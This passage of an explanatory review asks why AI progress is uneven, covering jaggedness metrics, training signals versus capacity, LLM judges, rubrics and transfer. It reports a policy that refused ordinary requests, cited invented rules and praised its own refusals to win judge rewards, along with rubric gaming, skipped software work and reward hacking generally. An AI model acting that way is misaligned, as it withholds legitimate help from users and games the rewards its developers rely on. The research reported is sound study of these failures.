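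Small gains may be noise, as Tu and colleagues' re-runs of mathematics benchmarks suggested. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each on such benchmarks, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in the scores. Different hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. Many published gains from reinforcement learning on small models fell within this range. The rise on FrontierMath is far too large to be noise, but a three-point gain on a short test of humour could be.

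### Measuring jaggedness

AI researchers often call this unevenness *jaggedness*. In a Google DeepMind preprint, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) define it relative to people. People are also better at some tasks than others, so a model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, even if it is better or worse than people overall.

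A *jaggedness profile* puts every task on a common scale:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The researchers suggest limiting z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extremely superhuman ability doesn't dominate. The *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across tasks. It is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. Subtracting the previous generation's J from the new generation's shows whether models are becoming more jagged or less.

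The preprint's only worked example uses two tasks, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

By this measure Gemini became smoother, because it improved much more on the puzzles, its weaker task. Morris and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration and leave measuring real models to future research. Two tasks can't show whether models in general are becoming smoother.

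The example also shows how much the result depends on the tests. AIME has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a z of only 2.50, while a perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both would still have a J of 0.47. Once a model reached the maximum mathematics score, any improvement on the puzzles would make it look smoother.

The human baselines also differ, because the mathematics score compares the model with people the preprint treats as experts, while the puzzle score compares it with people in general. If the mathematics baseline were the general population, Gemini 2.5 Pro might well reach the limit of 3, which would raise its J from 1.50 to 2.01 with no change in the model. For joke writing or conversation, researchers would first have to agree on a score and collect human averages and standard deviations for it.

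Morris and colleagues also distinguish benchmarked jaggedness from the jaggedness that users perceive. The two can differ because users prompt a model poorly, or because the benchmark doesn't represent what they need.

### Stalled or unmeasured

Much of the public discussion concerns perceived jaggedness. Firstpost quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that Gemini could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad yet still made simple mistakes in school mathematics. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argues that AI capabilities will remain extremely uneven. Both views are plausible, but an example and a forecast don't measure how uneven abilities are. Hassabis's example also comes entirely from mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

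No measurement yet allows a numerical comparison of how fast models have improved at mathematics and at humour. Mathematics scores have risen very quickly, but agents still fail most tasks on a harder technical benchmark. Models have improved a great deal on short tests of pragmatic understanding, and some of those tests now leave little room for improvement, but progress in conversation is largely unmeasured. It is unknown whether models write funnier jokes than they did in 2023. Their fiction has probably improved, judging by writers' impressions and a few scores, while answers from different companies' models have become more alike.

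Researchers could fill part of this gap with Patel and colleagues' collection, which already contains answers to the same 100 requests from models released over more than three years. Readers could rate a sample of the answers in random order, without knowing the models or their release dates, so that a change in the readers' standards would not be mistaken for a change in the writing.

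## Training signal or model capacity

Nobody has measured how far humour or conversation lags behind mathematics, but several researchers have explained why a lag should exist. Most cite the training signal. Few argue that the lagging tasks exceed what today's models could learn, although that is hard to rule out.

### Where the explanations differ

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy compares AI with the computers of the 1980s. He argues that the best way to predict which jobs those computers would change was to ask whether someone could write the work down as a fixed set of steps. For AI, he argues, the best question is whether a model can practise the work for an automatic reward. His examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and getting people to spend time watching videos. Minutes watched are easy to count whether or not viewers are glad they watched, so a task can be verifiable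 in his sense even if its score is a poor proxy for the intended goal.

In a later interview, *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he added a second factor, attributing uneven abilities to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He also said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggested using a council of LLM judges for writing.

Wei gives a more mechanical reason, which is that tasks with his five properties allow many training steps that each carry a lot of information. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one, a problem suited to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and tests them. Only the outer hexagon's size matters, so the proxy and the target are the same. His law is most convincing for such problems, where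 Goodhart's law does not apply.

Toner asks where else developers can grade answers automatically, and how far gains in those areas will carry over to others. She says reasoning models suit tasks with easily checked answers, which people often confuse with questions that have definite answers. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a given substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes laboratory work. It is easy to check whether a poem meets certain constraints, even though there is no single right poem. She guesses that automatic grading will spread to only a small share of the tasks people care about. She expects the resulting skills to generalise well enough that a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples will be enough for many other tasks.

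Toner also quotes people who are more optimistic about tasks without verifiers. Lambert thinks reasoning models could improve in many areas where nobody would expect it, including some that are not verifiable. Kokotajlo and co-authors (2025) forecast that models will become good enough at subjective judgements, such as how good a piece of work is, to train on their own judgements. Lambert is counting on transfer, and Kokotajlo's group expects more capable models to provide a better training signal, so neither view relies on capacity alone.

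### Three comparisons

The table groups the evidence from the six cases by three comparisons: a better signal with the same model, a larger model with the same signal, and elicitation. To test the signal fairly, researchers have to score both copies of the model on a measure that neither reward used. To test size fairly, they have to compare models pretrained on the same data.

| Case | Better signal, same model | Larger model, same signal | Elicitation |
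|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Larger reward models raised the peak gold score | A larger policy started higher but peaked at almost the same KL distance | No test |
| Human approval | Rewarding correctness made answers more correct and less misleading | No test | Assistants that accepted the wrong poet could name the right one |
| Software tests | No test | No test | Claude Opus 4.5 usually admitted to skipped work when asked |
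| Answer keys | Renaming the objects in a puzzle check prevented shortcuts | No clean test | Given many attempts, base models often matched trained ones on final answers |
| Humour | New judging criteria changed the kind of joke, but nobody collected human ratings | More trainable weights left laughter short of its goal, but other settings also changed | Reasoning first improved one model's explanations of jokes |
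| Pragmatic understanding | Training on self-written exercises raised scores on human-written questions | A 70-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion one pretrained on the same data | Step-by-step prompting brought GPT-4 to the human average |

In all four cases where researchers improved the signal and measured the result independently, the result improved. This favours the signal explanation, though researchers tend to run such experiments where they already know how to build a better reward. The evidence in the model size column is much weaker, because few groups can afford to pretrain several models that differ only in size. Coding, the standard example of a verifiable task, has no entry in either of the first two columns.

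### Language models as reward models

Many of the other experiments on this question use a language model as the reward where no verifier exists. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model trained with several kinds of reward. Fixed rules check logic, code and instruction following, and a model checks answers in science and mathematics. For tasks without a verifier, a reasoning model estimates how likely each response is to beat a fixed reference response. The developers give no reward to responses that invent citations, claim too much or mix languages.

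*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) shows why developers add such rules. Its developers trained a policy against a judge that had been trained on another model's preferences. Knowledge, reasoning and mathematics improved, but the policy became less reliable at answering in the requested language. The policy's hidden reasoning was not included in what the judge scored. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score rose. A revised reward that discouraged both very long and very short reasoning still shortened it by 60% and lowered the score on AIME problems by more than 25 points. Using a verifier for 30% of the prompts did not solve the problem either.

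*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied the judge and kept the policies fixed, using the gold-model design that Gao and colleagues had applied to reward models. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce its scores. Some scored responses immediately, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

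The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) alongside the outcome of training.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Outcome by gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, immediate score, with a list of criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
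| 4B, reasoning, taught with the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, taught with the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |

Agreement predicted the outcome poorly. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, while a judge less than a third its size, with lower agreement, produced high gold scores. Among judges that scored immediately, larger ones raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but none prevented it.

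The responses behind these results weaken their apparent support for the signal explanation. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy refused ordinary requests, cited invented rules against them and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The gold judge scored these responses highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against this strategy. GPT-4.1 made the same error on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where it gave the 8-billion-parameter policy a score of 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The better judge apparently avoided the errors that small judges make and the gold judge does not, but the policy could still exploit errors that the gold judge makes as well.

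*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that the main problem with judges is poor calibration. If a judge scores responses at 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct, and this should stay true as the policy changes. Staying calibrated as the policy changes is much harder. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to 1,000 responses, of which 800 are correct. If training makes the incorrect ones five times as common and the correct ones no more common, only 44% of the responses scored at 0.8 will be correct, even though the judge has not changed.

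#### Rewards from rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a particular request. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the reward is usually the share of criteria the response meets. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail reward is too coarse for instructions with several requirements. Suppose a letter has five requirements, and three attempts meet two, three and four of them. A pass-or-fail reward gives every attempt zero, while a rubric gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the policy can learn which attempt was best.

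A policy can game a rubric by satisfying a criterion's wording without serving its purpose. For example, an invented study may satisfy "supports the argument with evidence" unless the judge looks the study up. The policy can also neglect whatever the rubric leaves out, as the joke-writing model did when its judge's criteria rewarded originality and the jokes became absurd. The judge can also be wrong about any criterion. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) cites judges that accepted a lone bracket, or a bare claim to be correct, as a correct answer.

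The gold judge wrote the list of criteria in the table above as a rubric for each request. The rubric raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 but added only two points after fine-tuning, and the policies still hacked the reward. Rubrics written by experts might do better, since they could include faults that the gold judge misses.

### Weak and noisy rewards

A small change to a reward can matter a good deal even with a reliable answer key. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to answer questions with a search tool. One reward required an exact match with the reference answer. Two others gave partial credit through F1, which measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference. If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the model answers "President Barack Obama",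 exact match gives 0 and F1 gives 0.8.

The untrained model matched 9.2% of answers exactly. After equal amounts of training, the average share of exact matches ranged from 27.1% to 30.7% across the three rewards. The exact-match reward produced the lowest average in all three repetitions, even though the researchers were measuring exact matches. This is probably because a weak model often gets every attempt wrong, and an exact-match reward, unlike partial credit, then scores all the attempts the same. The experiment did not establish this explanation, but it does show that the score developers want to raise is not always the best one to train on.

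In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with different pretraining on just eight mathematics problems, using the same kind of reward. Before the training reward levelled off, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points on MATH-500, and a Llama 3.2 model with twice as many parameters gained 10.8. Llama's reward levelled off after 55 updates, compared with 170 for Qwen, apparently because Llama was memorising the problems.

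Some of Qwen's larger gain may be misleading. Llama had already been instruction-tuned, so Qwen may have had more to learn about how to format answers. The pretraining data of a related Qwen model also seems to have included MATH-500 problems. However, Qwen also gained more on a set of hard science questions, 7.0 points compared with Llama's 3.9.

Rahman and colleagues then put wrong answers in the key for some problems. When at least half the answers were wrong, Llama did worse on new mathematics problems but its training reward stayed about the same, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers too. Its responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the failure. The researchers found instead that its reasoning often didn't support its final answers.

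Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning largely fixed its failure to learn from scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards computed from its own outputs. This did not require a larger model or a cleaner reward. Fine-tuning on final solutions to the same problems did not work. Further pretraining on mathematics made the worked reasoning more effective but could not replace it. Worked examples are a training signal and further pretraining raises capacity, so the results give some support to both explanations.

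### Training in several domains

A poor training signal for other tasks would matter less if training on mathematics made models better at everything. *To Mix or To Merge (2026)* tested transfer between five domains with automatic rewards. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 14 million examples, then trained copies of the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, either in one domain or in all five. The table shows scores on one test per domain.

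| Test | Before RL | Maths | Coding | Science | Instructions | Agent tasks | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME 2024) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 81.2 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 58.5 | 46.6 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| Instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 59.5 | 40.8 | 61.2 |
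| Agent tasks (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

Training on mathematics, coding or science also improved scores in the other two. Mathematics training raised the science score more than science training did, perhaps because the science test depends more on calculation than on knowledge. Training in other domains barely improved performance on agent tasks, which require the model to use tools over several turns. The researchers attribute this to the lack of tool use in that training.

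The mixed run did slightly better on agent tasks than the run trained on them alone, although agent tasks made up only about 12% of its prompts. Training on other domains therefore seems to help once a model has some practice at the task itself, which is close to what Toner predicted. However, the mixed run also trained for 1,000 updates instead of 400, which may explain part of the gain.

Every domain in this experiment had a verifier. The closest evidence of transfer to tasks without one is that training models to reason about technical problems improved their explanations of jokes. But explaining a joke has fairly clear right answers, and nobody has shown comparable transfer to writing jokes that people enjoy.

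### Why signal and capacity are hard to separate

Suppose researchers train a small and a large model with a poor reward and a good one, and the models get these scores on the target.

| | Poor reward | Good reward |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 60 |
| Large model | 50 | 85 |

The score rises by 45 points from the first cell to the last. A better reward alone adds 20 and a larger model alone adds 10. The remaining 15 appear only when both change, so an experiment that changed only one factor would miss them. There is no correct way to divide those 15 points between signal and capacity.

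#### Better judges

Capacity affects the signal most directly when a model is the judge. People can often recognise good work that they could not produce, and Toner suggests that the same may be true of models. But accurate judging also depends on training. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models about 4,000 difficult science and mathematics questions, each with a reference answer and another model's response, and asked whether the response matched the reference. When judges saw only the final answer and had to reply briefly, a specialised verifier with 9 billion parameters was right 89.1% of the time. It was more accurate than general models with up to 32 billion parameters, although larger general models were sometimes better at recognising correct answers in unfamiliar forms.

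*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) replaces the separate judge with the policy itself, which serves as an implicit verifier that gives graded rewards. Enlarging the policy therefore also changes the reward, which rules out a clean comparison of model sizes under a fixed signal.

#### Partial success

A more capable model also gets more information from the same verifier. For example, in the programming task with 14 requirements described in the opening section, each model had to reproduce an experiment from *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In that experiment, a small neural network has to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players choose which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and both plan their moves with a search algorithm.

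Twelve models made three attempts each. GPT-3's code hardly made sense. GPT-3.5 defined a digit classifier correctly but either didn't train it on sparse pixels or got the game wrong. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real search and debate, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle errors, such as omitting a minus sign, which made the lying player cooperate with the honest one. From GPT-5 onwards most attempts largely succeeded, and with GPT-5.6 all three did. Counting only full successes would have shown almost nothing before GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

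To see how this affects training, suppose a model makes 16 attempts and meets each of the 14 requirements independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that one attempt meets all 14 | Chance of at least one full success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 4.4% | 51% |
| 95% | 49% | Over 99.9% |

If a model meets each requirement 50% of the time, it would almost never learn anything from a reward for full success. A reward for each requirement could still separate its attempts, since some would meet five requirements and others nine. At 95%, a reward for full success alone is an excellent training signal. The verifier is the same in every row, so a task can start to look verifiable just because models have become better at it.

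Rahman and colleagues could use only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for their graph puzzles, because models with 1.5 and 3 billion solved none of the puzzles in 16 attempts.

The reproduction experiment is limited evidence about training because it covers one task, with three attempts per model, and nobody trained a model on the 14 requirements. It also does not show that the same pattern will hold for tasks such as research or humour, where no one can list the requirements in advance.

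#### Finding exploits

Greater capacity can make a flawed reward more harmful. Pan et al. (2022) found that more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more. The agents acted in simulated environments such as traffic control, so the result may not apply directly to language models.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* starts from the fact that language model training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Suppose that each update uses 1,024 responses. An exploit that the policy produces once in 1,000 responses will appear about once per update. One that it produces once in a billion will appear about once in a million updates, so even a judge that always accepts it may do no harm. Developers therefore need to check the judge for errors and also know how often the starting policy exploits them.

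Both of these can change with capacity. A larger policy may find exploits that a smaller one would not, while a stronger judge may reject them. The policy's ability to do the task honestly also matters. On the train puzzles, GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than the weaker GPT-5 nano, perhaps because it could find the real rule more often. Gao and colleagues also found no sign that a larger policy exploited a reward model sooner. Long training can evidently make up for a policy's small size in finding exploits. The Llama policy that fooled its judges had only 8 billion parameters, and its gold score began to rise quickly only after 700 to 1,000 updates.

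### Other explanations for uneven progress

#### Data coverage

Some gaps may come from the pretraining data. Karpathy recalls in the interview that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 and says this was because OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data. He was repeating something he had read online, so the example is only an illustration.

Rahman and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen models provides better evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-1.5B but had extra pretraining on about a trillion tokens of mathematics. When both were trained on eight mathematics problems, the specialised model kept improving for 302 updates, compared with 170 for the general model. It gained more on the hard science questions (10.5 points against 7.0) but slightly less on MATH-500. Pretraining data can change how much models of the same size learn from the same reward.

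Coverage explains humour less easily. Pretraining data must contain an enormous number of jokes, since models often repeat old ones. It contains much less information about who laughed at them, which a reward would need to supply.

#### Developers' attention

Developers put more work into tasks that customers will pay for. Karpathy thinks companies could build many other verifiable training environments but don't because the resulting skills would not be very useful. Toner notes that models could practise writing poems under constraints, but that developers do not seem to have made this a priority.

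Verifiability alone does not easily explain one of Karpathy's examples. He says that leading models advised walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is obvious and a program could check it, and the same models could rewrite large programs. They may not have been trained on questions of this kind, or they may have applied a familiar pattern about short distances too literally.

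The effects of attention and verifiability are hard to separate because companies have good reasons to work on tasks that are both valuable and easy to check. A useful test would be to spend the same effort on an easily checked task that nobody cares about and a valued task that is hard to check. If only the neglected task improved quickly, lack of attention would explain why it had lagged, but not why the valued task did.

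#### Disagreement about the target

Wei's first property is that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Progress on jokes or fiction might therefore be slow because people disagree about what is good, even if checking is easy. In *VerifyBench*, annotators' agreement on whether answers were correct was 0.88 to 0.92, compared with the 0.41 for experts judging stories, although the figures may come from different measures.

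The more readers disagree, the more of them it takes to get a reliable signal. If 90% of readers prefer one of two jokes, a majority vote of three readers will identify the favourite about 97% of the time. If 55% prefer it, the vote needs about 270 readers to identify it 95% of the time.

An experiment could separate the effect of disagreement between raters from the effect of slow checking. Chemists would agree on whether a reaction had worked but might have to wait days for the result, while readers can rate a joke in seconds but often disagree. If developers gave a model the same number of labels for each task, slower learning on the jokes would point to disagreement as the obstacle. If the model learned both equally fast but the chemistry labels took far longer to collect, slow checking would be the more important obstacle. Developers would first need to show that the model had enough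 capacity for both tasks, for example by testing whether it could already produce some good answers to each.
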